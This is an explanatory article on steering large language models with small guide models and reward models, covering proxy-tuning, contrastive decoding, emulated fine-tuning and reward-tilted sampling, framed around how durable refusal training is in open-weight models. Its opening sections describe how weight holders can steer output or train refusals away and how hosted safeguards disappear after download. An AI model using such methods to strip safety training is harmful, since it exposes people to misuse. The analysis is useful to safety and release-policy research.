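# Small guide models and the durability of refusal training in large open-weight models

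## Token probabilities, refusal training and open weights

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Before releasing such a model, most developers give it refusal training, which is further training to decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. But a much smaller guide model running alongside the large one can shift its predictions without changing those weights. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced a helpful version of this, called proxy-tuning, in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Using guides with 7 billion weights, they closed 88% of the gap in test scores between Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and the version Meta had trained for chat.

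If a small model can steer a large one that far, how durable is the large one's refusal training? The answer depends largely on how refusal training changes a model's predictions and on who controls the computer running the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone could control the computer it runs on.

### From scores to words

At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies are large. The gpt-oss models, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, share one of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so every token they write involves 201,088 scores. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the probability of token $i$ is

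$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one. These probabilities form the token distribution.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and only three tokens can come next: "Paris" with a logit of 5, "a" with 3 and "the" with 2. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change them. Adding 2 to "a" alone multiplies its odds against each of the other tokens by $e^2$, about 7.4, so "a" and "Paris" then have a probability of 49% each.

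The software that runs the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back in, the model computes a fresh set of logits, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one factor per token, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train models after pretraining, writes as

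$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so choosing a different token early in a reply can make the rest completely different.

The softmax and the draw are ordinary arithmetic done after the weights have produced the logits, and whoever runs the software can alter the logits first. The common "temperature" setting, for example, makes output more or less varied by dividing every logit by a constant.

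### What training changes

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at answering people. In one of Lambert's examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

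Those later stages go by the name of post-training. In instruction tuning, developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model on them with the same objective as in pretraining, so that the tokens of a good reply become more probable. Next, usually, comes training on preferences, and here developers often build a reward model: a model that scores text by how well it meets some preference. It is typically a language model itself, with a small added layer that outputs a single number in place of a distribution over tokens. Developers gather pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and fit the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ so that the probability of someone preferring the first reply is

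$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the softmax with two options, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then produces replies over many rounds, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Which replies score highly depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model, which may concern politeness, accuracy, safety or anything else on which someone can rank two texts.

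Refusal training uses these same tools. Developers include harmful requests in the examples, with refusals as the good replies, or they give refusals the higher reward. The effect can be large. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of two small, now old models and had GPT-4 judge the output. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions and the chat version for none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. The Llama chat model began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

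Refusal training changes a model's weights without adding a separate part to inspect requests. The base and chat versions have the same architecture, including the final softmax, but their different weights give them different probabilities of refusing a harmful request. The base models had already learned from pretraining what a refusal looks like, because people who write "I cannot" in ordinary text seldom go on to do what was asked. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama's replies with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, without any additional training.

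Two small model families are limited evidence for a general claim about how refusals look, and newer methods train refusal differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for instance, describes training a model to assess the user's intent before it commits to a decision. But this method also adjusts the model's weights, and so changes its token probabilities.

### Measuring the change

How far has training moved a model's predictions? The usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

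$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average log of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, with the most weight given to tokens that $P$ makes likely. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

As an invented example, suppose every possible opening of a reply to a harmful request is either a refusal or not, and that the base model gives refusals a probability of 10% while the tuned model gives them 98%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. If training had raised refusals only from 10% to 12%, the divergence would be about 0.002. Swapping the two models in the first case changes the divergence to 3.20, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

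Because a model produces a new distribution at every step, researchers can compute the KL divergence separately for each token of a reply and see where training changed the reply most. *SAVeR²* (2026) averages the divergence at each position separately for a safety dataset and a general one. A high value on the safety data and a low value on the general data would indicate that training mostly changed how the model handles harmful requests. Developers also commonly use KL divergence during training to penalise a model for drifting too far from a saved earlier version, so that optimising for reward does not ruin its general abilities.

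The other recurring number in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests in which someone is trying to get past the refusals, and call the figure without an attack the harmfulness rate. Readers need both to judge an attack's effect, since a 60% rate under attack is an increase of 60 percentage points for a model that starts at 0% but only 5 points for one that starts at 55%. The rate also depends on which requests are in the test and on who or what judges the replies. It doesn't account for the quality of the answers, so a confident reply full of mistakes can score the same as one that would help somebody do harm.

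### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Most people use language models through hosted services, where the weights stay on a company's servers and users exchange text with the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Much of a hosted service's safety comes from the system. Filters can block harmful requests before they reach the model and harmful replies before they reach the user. The company can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts and patch a weakness for everyone at once.

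Little of this survives a download.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the file, but the new holder can alter the weights or steer the output |
| Removal of harmful material from training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Comes with the file |
| Input and output filters | In separate software | Work only if the new operator runs them |
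| Account and identity checks | In the company's service | Gone |
| Monitoring for misuse | In the company's service | Gone |

Some developers publish filters alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that users can trivially disable such add-ons, but still finds them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts for other companies to build into their products. OpenAI says businesses that adopt gpt-oss will, in some settings, have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted models.

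Licences are an even weaker barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as a sign that legal protections offer little practical security once the weights are public. On a machine the developer does not control, refusal training therefore has to provide protection that a hosted service spreads over several safeguards.

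### Why developers release weights, and why they cannot take them back

An "open-weight" release need only include the model's weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include training data and code, and few qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The weights are enough here, since they are all anyone needs to run and change a model.

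There are substantial reasons to release a model's weights. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but people who could never spend that much can download one to study, adapt and build on. They can tune it for languages with no commercial market, or run it on their own machines so that medical and legal records stay there. Mozilla points to farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that a company's own staff missed, and much of the research on refusal depends on this access. Running a large model doesn't always take much hardware, since the larger gpt-oss model, with 117 billion weights, fits on a single high-end graphics chip.

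Open-weight models are also not far behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release dates of several flagship open-weight models with the dates when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. Most lagged by roughly two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. An index of general ability is a rough guide to danger, but these lags suggest that refusals in downloadable models now restrict access to fairly recent capabilities.

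A release is also permanent. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies remain on private disks and anyone who has one can post it again. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that it could not add protections or revoke access. This is why so much of the argument over release policy is about testing models beforehand. A developer who discovers after release that a model's refusals are too easy to overcome can publish a more resistant version, but users don't have to switch to it.

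## How two small models can change a large model's predictions

Proxy-tuning imitates the effect of training a large model without changing its weights. A developer tunes a small model and, for each token to be generated, measures how its logits (the scores for each possible next token) differ from those of the untuned version. The developer then adds that difference to the large model's logits before the softmax.

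### One token of proxy-tuning

The method needs three models: a large base model, a small tuned model, and the small model as it was before tuning. Liu and colleagues call the small tuned model the expert and its untuned twin the anti-expert. The software writes each token as follows:

1. It gives all three models the same text, namely the prompt and whatever the reply contains so far.
2. Each model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
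3. The software subtracts the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's. Tokens that tuning promoted get a positive difference, and tokens that it demoted get a negative one.
4. It adds these differences to the large model's logits, applies the softmax and picks a token.

It then appends that token to the text for all three models and starts again. If $s_L$, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the logits of the large, small tuned and small untuned models, the new token distribution is

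$$\tilde{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left[\, s_L + \alpha\,(s_+ - s_-) \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\alpha = 0$ the small models have no effect, and at $\alpha = 1$ the full difference between them is applied to the large model's predictions.

Suppose someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a large base model. Its training text included plenty of quizzes and worksheets, where one question often follows another, so it tends to continue with a second question. Say that only three tokens can come next: "What", which would start another question, "The", which would start an answer, and "I". These are invented logits for the three models, with $\alpha$ at 1:

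| Next token | Large base | Small untuned | Small tuned | Small pair's difference | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 66.5% | 17% |
| "The" | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 24.5% | 77% |
| "I" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 6% |

The large model will now probably answer the question, whereas without the small models it would probably have asked another one. Halving the strength of the small models' adjustment would give "The" a probability of 51%, and doubling it would give 96%.

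Neither small model needs to have learned the name of the capital. Once the reply reads "The capital of France is", tuning probably hasn't changed the small model's score for "Paris" relative to other cities, so the difference is close to zero and the next word depends on the large model's own prediction. Ideally, the small pair only makes the large model more likely to answer, and the facts in the answer come from the large model.

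The same rule can be written with probabilities, because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$\tilde{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p_L(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{p_+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_-(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

In the example, tuning raises the small model's probability for "The" from 23% to 74%, a ratio of about 3.2. The ratio is 0.26 for "What" and 0.71 for "I". Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives 17%, 77% and 6% again. A token therefore ends up with a high probability if the large model already gave it a reasonable probability and tuning raised its probability in the small model.

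### Where the idea came from

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the same equation in *DExperts*, before it had its current name, to keep models from producing toxic text. They tuned both small models, one on inoffensive online comments and the other on toxic ones, and used the difference between them to steer GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Without guidance, GPT-2 had a 52% chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 continuations of a harmless prompt. Guidance cut that to about 12%, and the smallest pair did slightly better than a pair of models each as large as GPT-2 Large. Guidance made the text less fluent by an automatic measure, especially with the smallest pair, but human raters found the largest pair's output as fluent as plain GPT-2's.

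The arithmetic is the same whatever the two small models have learned. A second experiment used one model tuned on positive film reviews and another tuned on negative ones. From neutral prompts, unguided GPT-2 wrote positive continuations half the time. Adding the difference between the pair's predictions raised this to 94%, and subtracting it lowered it to 4%.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used a subtraction with no tuned model in it. They took the log-probabilities of a large model and subtracted those of a small one from the same family, in one case a 13-billion-weight model and a 125-million-weight model. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction penalises those habits. Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method. Proxy-tuning contains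 the same contrast, which a regrouping of its terms makes visible:

$$s_L + (s_+ - s_-) = s_+ + (s_L - s_-)$$

On the left, a large model borrows the effect of tuning. On the right, a small tuned model borrows the effect of more pretraining.

Why should a difference in log-probabilities capture what tuning did? Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, give a derivation. They treat tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest reward, minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for its KL divergence from the base model. For a prompt $x$ and a whole answer $y$, this problem has an exact solution:

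$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The tuned model is the base model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward $r$, and $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. The equation also works in reverse. Given any tuned model and its base, the log of the ratio between their probabilities acts as an implicit reward, even if the developer never used a reward model. Mitchell and colleagues take that reward from a small pair and apply it to a large base model, which they call emulated fine-tuning. (An explicit reward model can do the steering too.)

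In one of their examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives the right kind of answer, a city, but names the wrong one. The large base model gives high probability to correct facts about him, including his birth year, which doesn't answer the question. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio ranks the year lower and leaves the right city as the most probable answer.

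They used this method to find out what each stage of training contributes. They tested three model families on 256 prompts from each of two datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. A large base model steered by a pair of small models closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. Steering a small base model with a pair of large models did more for helpfulness. GPT-4's fact-checking agreed with human annotators on only 61 of 100 answers, but when the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

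### The Llama 2 experiments

Mitchell and colleagues were mainly studying what training does. Liu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on proxy-tuning, wanted to know how well the same equation would do as a substitute for tuning, and ran it on established tests. Their guides were the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and its base version, and they steered the 13-billion and 70-billion base models. These models are now several generations old, but the experiment is still the clearest comparison with direct tuning, because Meta had released a chat version at every size. The results for the 70-billion model, in percent, were:

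| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B base with guidance | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Prompts with hateful statements (toxic replies, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
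| Misleading questions, open answers (true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Guidance closed 88% of the gap on average, but the results varied widely across tasks. It closed 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions but only 53% on arithmetic. On open answers to misleading questions, the guided model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model that Meta had tuned directly, and were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that adjusting a model's outputs may preserve knowledge that changing its weights damages.

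Guidance influenced how the large model chose reasoning steps more than how it stated results. In the arithmetic answers, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to decide what to calculate, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. Guidance could also raise the probability of tokens that a base model would almost never produce. When the researchers tuned the small model on arithmetic solutions that always put four hash marks before the final answer, the guided large models used the hash marks in more than 99.7% of their answers, although no one had trained them on that format.

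The method worked less well for programming. With a 7-billion-weight code model as the guide, the 70-billion base model's score on a set of Python exercises rose from 62.0% to 70.7%. The code model scored 68.9% by itself, and the directly tuned 70-billion model scored 89.2%. On a second set of programming problems, the guided model scored 50.6%, below its guide's 53.6%. The large model therefore added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues think this is because more general pretraining doesn't help much once a model has specialised in code.

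### Borrowing reasoning from a smaller model

Training a model to reason may change fewer of its tokens than one would expect. Reasoning seems harder to imitate one token at a time than politeness, which is largely a matter of style, because reasoning models write out long workings, check them and back up when they find a mistake. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 50 solutions to maths problems by a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model after reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) and fed them, token by token, to the same model before that training. The earlier model's top prediction matched the next token more than 95% of the time. Many of the mismatches came at tokens that begin a check, a new approach or a correction.

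They then applied the difference between small trained and untrained Qwen models to the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, it scored 68.6% without guidance, 73.7% with a 1.5-billion pair, 79.0% with a 7-billion pair and 80.7% with a 14-billion pair. Training the large model directly gave 81.3%. On harder competition problems, the best guided score was 18.3%, well below the 27.6% from direct training. Each unguided score comes from a single run that always took the most probable token, while the others average 32 runs with random sampling, so the exact gains are a little uncertain. Results were weaker with Llama models, where an 8-billion pair raised a 70-billion model's score on the 500 problems from 26.2% to 33.1%.

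Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-weight one. The large model's average score over six tests in maths, science and programming rose from 35.0 to 42.5. A version of it given full reasoning training averaged 60.2, so guidance closed about 30% of the gap. A 7-billion-weight guide helped more. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, it raised the score from 14.6% to 35.8%, compared with 22.5% for the 1.5-billion guide. Running the extra models one after another slowed text generation by a quarter, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same method to models that reason about images.

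These results are good evidence that guidance changes more than a model's tone. But the guide has to be good at the skill it transfers, and a large model steered by a tiny guide still performs much worse than one that has had the full training.

### When the models split text differently

In the original method, the guides needn't come from the large model's family, but all three models must use the same vocabulary because their logits are added entry by entry. Each entry must stand for the same piece of text in every model's list. The entries would not match if, for example, one vocabulary had a single token for " world" and another built the word from two.

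A rough solution is to match each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, though the two may not be equivalent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to steer models from three other families with their Qwen guide. All three improved on a set of 500 maths problems, one by 25.9 percentage points.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid the matching. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 possible values, and every token in every vocabulary is a sequence of bytes. If each model predicts the next byte instead of the next token, all three lists have the same entries and the addition works again.

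A model trained on tokens can predict the next byte badly when the text stops partway through a token. Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor". The obvious next letters are "ld", but a small model called OLMo 2 gives the token "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. Its training text always contained " world" as a single token, so " wor" was never followed by "ld". If the text stops at "Hello", the same model gives " world" a probability of 0.03. Hayase and colleagues' method therefore considers every valid way of dividing the text into tokens, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. For each possible next byte, it adds up the probabilities of the divisions that continue with that byte, and these totals are the model's prediction.

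They tested the method on ordinary instruction-following. The large model was Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, and the guides were the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI. On a test of open-ended instructions, guidance raised the base model's win rate from 0.9% to 33.5%, level with the small tuned model. On arithmetic word problems, the large model scored 55.3% alone, the small tuned model scored 51.9%, and the combination scored 76.6%. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the large model scored 27.8% alone, the small tuned model 35.2%, and the combination 59.5%. The base model's 27.8% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so much of what it had learned did not show in its answers until the small pair steered it to work through the questions.

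The method is slower because it generates text byte by byte. English text averages about four and a half characters per token in the paper's data, so this takes several times as many steps as generating tokens. The method also works only with vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, a common procedure that merges frequent sequences of bytes into tokens, but most current open-weight models use one. Because the small and large models no longer need to share a vocabulary, a developer can tune one small model and use the tuned and untuned versions to steer large models from many makers.

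### Where the approximation fails

Direct tuning would change the large model's logits by $\Delta_L$, and it changed the small model's by $\Delta_S$. Direct tuning of the large model gives $s_L + \Delta_L$ and proxy-tuning gives $s_L + \Delta_S$, so the error is $\Delta_S - \Delta_L$. The two methods give the same predictions only if this error is the same for every token in the vocabulary, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. This isn't guaranteed. For example, a small model may learn from tuning to avoid a kind of question that it usually gets wrong, and the large model would then inherit caution it doesn't need.

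*On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weak guide can make a large model worse at some tasks. Steering the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model with a pair of 1.1-billion-weight models raised its arithmetic score from 6.9% to 16.9%, but lowered its score on misleading questions from 46.1% to 31.5% and on general knowledge from 51.3% to 39.9%. On those two tests, the guide pulled the large model's performance down towards its own. A wide gap in size also seems to hurt reasoning transfer. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-weight pair recovered a larger share of the benefit of direct training in a 14-billion-weight model than in a 32-billion-weight one on five of six tests.

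Part of the problem is that a fixed $\alpha$ applies the same strength at every token. Fan and colleagues instead recalculate $\alpha$ at each step, choosing the value that moves the large model about as far, in KL divergence, as tuning moved the small one. With 7-billion-parameter guides, this raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average over five tests from 44.4 to 46.1, close to the 47.8 from full tuning. It also recovered much of the performance lost with 1.1-billion-parameter guides, but the scores on misleading questions and general knowledge stayed below those of the unguided model. The adjustment changes only the size of the shift, so it can't correct a guide that shifts predictions in the wrong direction.

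Very rare tokens cause a different kind of error. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", a nonsensical continuation to which their large model gave a probability of three in a billion. Their small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, so the token ranked highest on the ratio alone. They avoid this error by considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio for tokens to which their small tuned model gave a low probability. A light version of this filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions increased them to about 0.35.

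Small errors can do more damage when a model reasons at length. Zhang and colleagues describe a guided model that set up a geometry problem correctly but missed the idea needed to finish it. The guidance kept pushing the model to continue, and it repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens before guessing.

Even if the small pair's difference matched perfectly, another problem would remain, because the derivation from rewards applies to whole answers. The total $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could give, which no computer can calculate, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead, as proxy-tuning does. This gives different results from rescaling whole answers. Suppose a large model starts its answers with opening A or opening B, equally often. It finishes clearly 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Tuning has raised the small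 model's rate of clear finishes from 50% to 90% after either opening, without changing how often it uses each one.

| | Token by token | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening A | 50% | 82% |
| Chance of a clear finish | 74% | 90% |

The small models don't differ at the opening, so the token-by-token method leaves the choice at 50–50. Half the time the large model then starts with B, and the guidance takes effect too late to raise the chance of a clear finish above 50%. Reweighting whole answers favours A from the start, because A more often leads to a clear finish. A directly tuned model can also learn to favour A, since training adjusts its early choices according to how the answers turn out.

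Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured a similar effect. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions to find people who are both. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy", which starts with words that suit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then compared the scores with GPT-2's probabilities for a prompt that directly asked for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions and 0.090 when they multiplied token by token. This was a toy experiment with an old model and no tuned guide, so the size of the effect may not carry over to proxy-tuning, which worked well on many of the tests above despite the problem.

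*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the two versions the local and the global product. Like Chan and colleagues, it approximates the global product by generating many candidate texts in parallel. The software keeps a running weight for each candidate and occasionally drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. Using more candidates brings the result closer to reweighting whole answers but takes more computation.

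## How a small reward model guides a large model

Proxy-tuning steers a large model with the difference between two small language models. A single small reward model can also steer it, but most reward models give one score to a finished answer, while generating text requires a probability for every possible next token. The methods below address this mismatch in different ways, and some need much more compute to run than others.

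### Raising the reward without drifting too far

For a prompt $x$, a base model gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and a reward model gives it a score $r(x,y)$. The aim is a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, with a higher average score. If nothing else mattered, the solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. But a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a model that always gives the same answer has lost its variety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give these two reasons for also penalising distance from the original model:

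$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the price of each unit of KL divergence. To find the solution, write out the KL divergence as a sum and divide everything by $-\beta$. The problem is then to minimise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values under the fraction line don't add up to one over all answers. Call their total $Z(x)$. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

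$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the solution. Researchers call $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted distribution, and emulated fine-tuning starts from its formula.

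Suppose a model gives a vague answer 80% of the time and a clear one 20% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The vague answer keeps its weight of 0.8, since $e^0$ is 1. The clear answer gets 0.2 × $e^2$, or about 1.48. Dividing both by their total of 2.28 gives probabilities of 35% for the vague answer and 65% for the clear one.

The tilted distribution has an average reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, so its reward minus penalty is 0.41. Both extremes score only 0.20. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.20 with no penalty, while always giving the clear answer gives a reward of 1 with a penalty of 0.80.

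A high $\beta$ keeps the model close to the original, while a low one gives the reward more influence over its answers. In this example, the clear answer's probability is 23% at $\beta = 5$, 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.98% at $\beta = 0.1$. As with logits, only the difference between the rewards matters.

### Why a score for finished answers is hard to use

No computer can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real model, which also has to choose its first word before any finished answer exists. The tilted probability of the next token is

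$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{\le t} \right]$$

The last factor is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the base model might finish the answer after that token. Estimating it with even one trial completion per candidate would take 201,088 completions for every token a gpt-oss model writes.

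A reward model trained on finished answers can score unfinished ones very inaccurately, because a fragment such as "You should never" could begin either good or terrible advice.

### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest remedy is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The large model writes N complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In the two-answer example, five attempts include at least one clear answer 67% of the time, close to the 65% from the exact formula with $\beta$ at 0.5. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) cites a result that best-of-N comes close to the tilted distribution in general.

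Best-of-N sampling requires the large model to generate N answers instead of one, and the reward model can only choose among those answers. If the large model generates a good answer once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts will include one only about 1.6% of the time.

Revising an answer can be more efficient than starting again. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a base model write four answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Then, twelve times, the software cuts the current answer at a random point, has the base model rewrite everything after the cut, and scores the result. It always accepts a rewrite that scores higher and sometimes accepts one that scores lower. At the paper's usual reward strength, it accepts a rewrite that scores one standard deviation lower about 3% of the time. With enough rounds, the procedure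 would sample exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, and twelve rounds give an approximation.

The method raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion weights, from 8.8 to 44.5 on a test of open-ended instructions and from 69.0% to 79.2% on maths problems. Llama 3 8B gained much less on the first test, from 1.5 to 3.9, so reward guidance does not make every base model a good assistant. Guidance also increased the average time Qwen3-8B-Base took per question on open-ended tests from 21 seconds to 415.

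The reward model could be very small. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on maths when Wang and colleagues guided it with a reward model of 0.6 billion weights, and 72.2% with one of 8 billion. On programming problems, it scored higher with the smaller reward model, at 62.2% compared with 50.0%.

### Scoring unfinished answers

Another remedy is to train a scorer for unfinished text. The "prefix scorer" in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* predicts from the text so far how good the finished answer will be. The software can use these predictions to adjust each token's probability, or it can generate several versions of the next block of text and continue from the highest-scoring one. With block-by-block selection, users can start reading once the first block is chosen, while best-of-N has to finish all its answers first.

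Sequential Monte Carlo, which copies strong candidates and drops weak ones, can use such scores to set its weights. After each block of text, the software multiplies each unfinished answer's weight by that answer's latest score. When the effective sample size gets too low, the software draws a new group of answers in proportion to their weights. The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one answer holds 70% of the weight and the others hold 10% each, it falls to 1.9.

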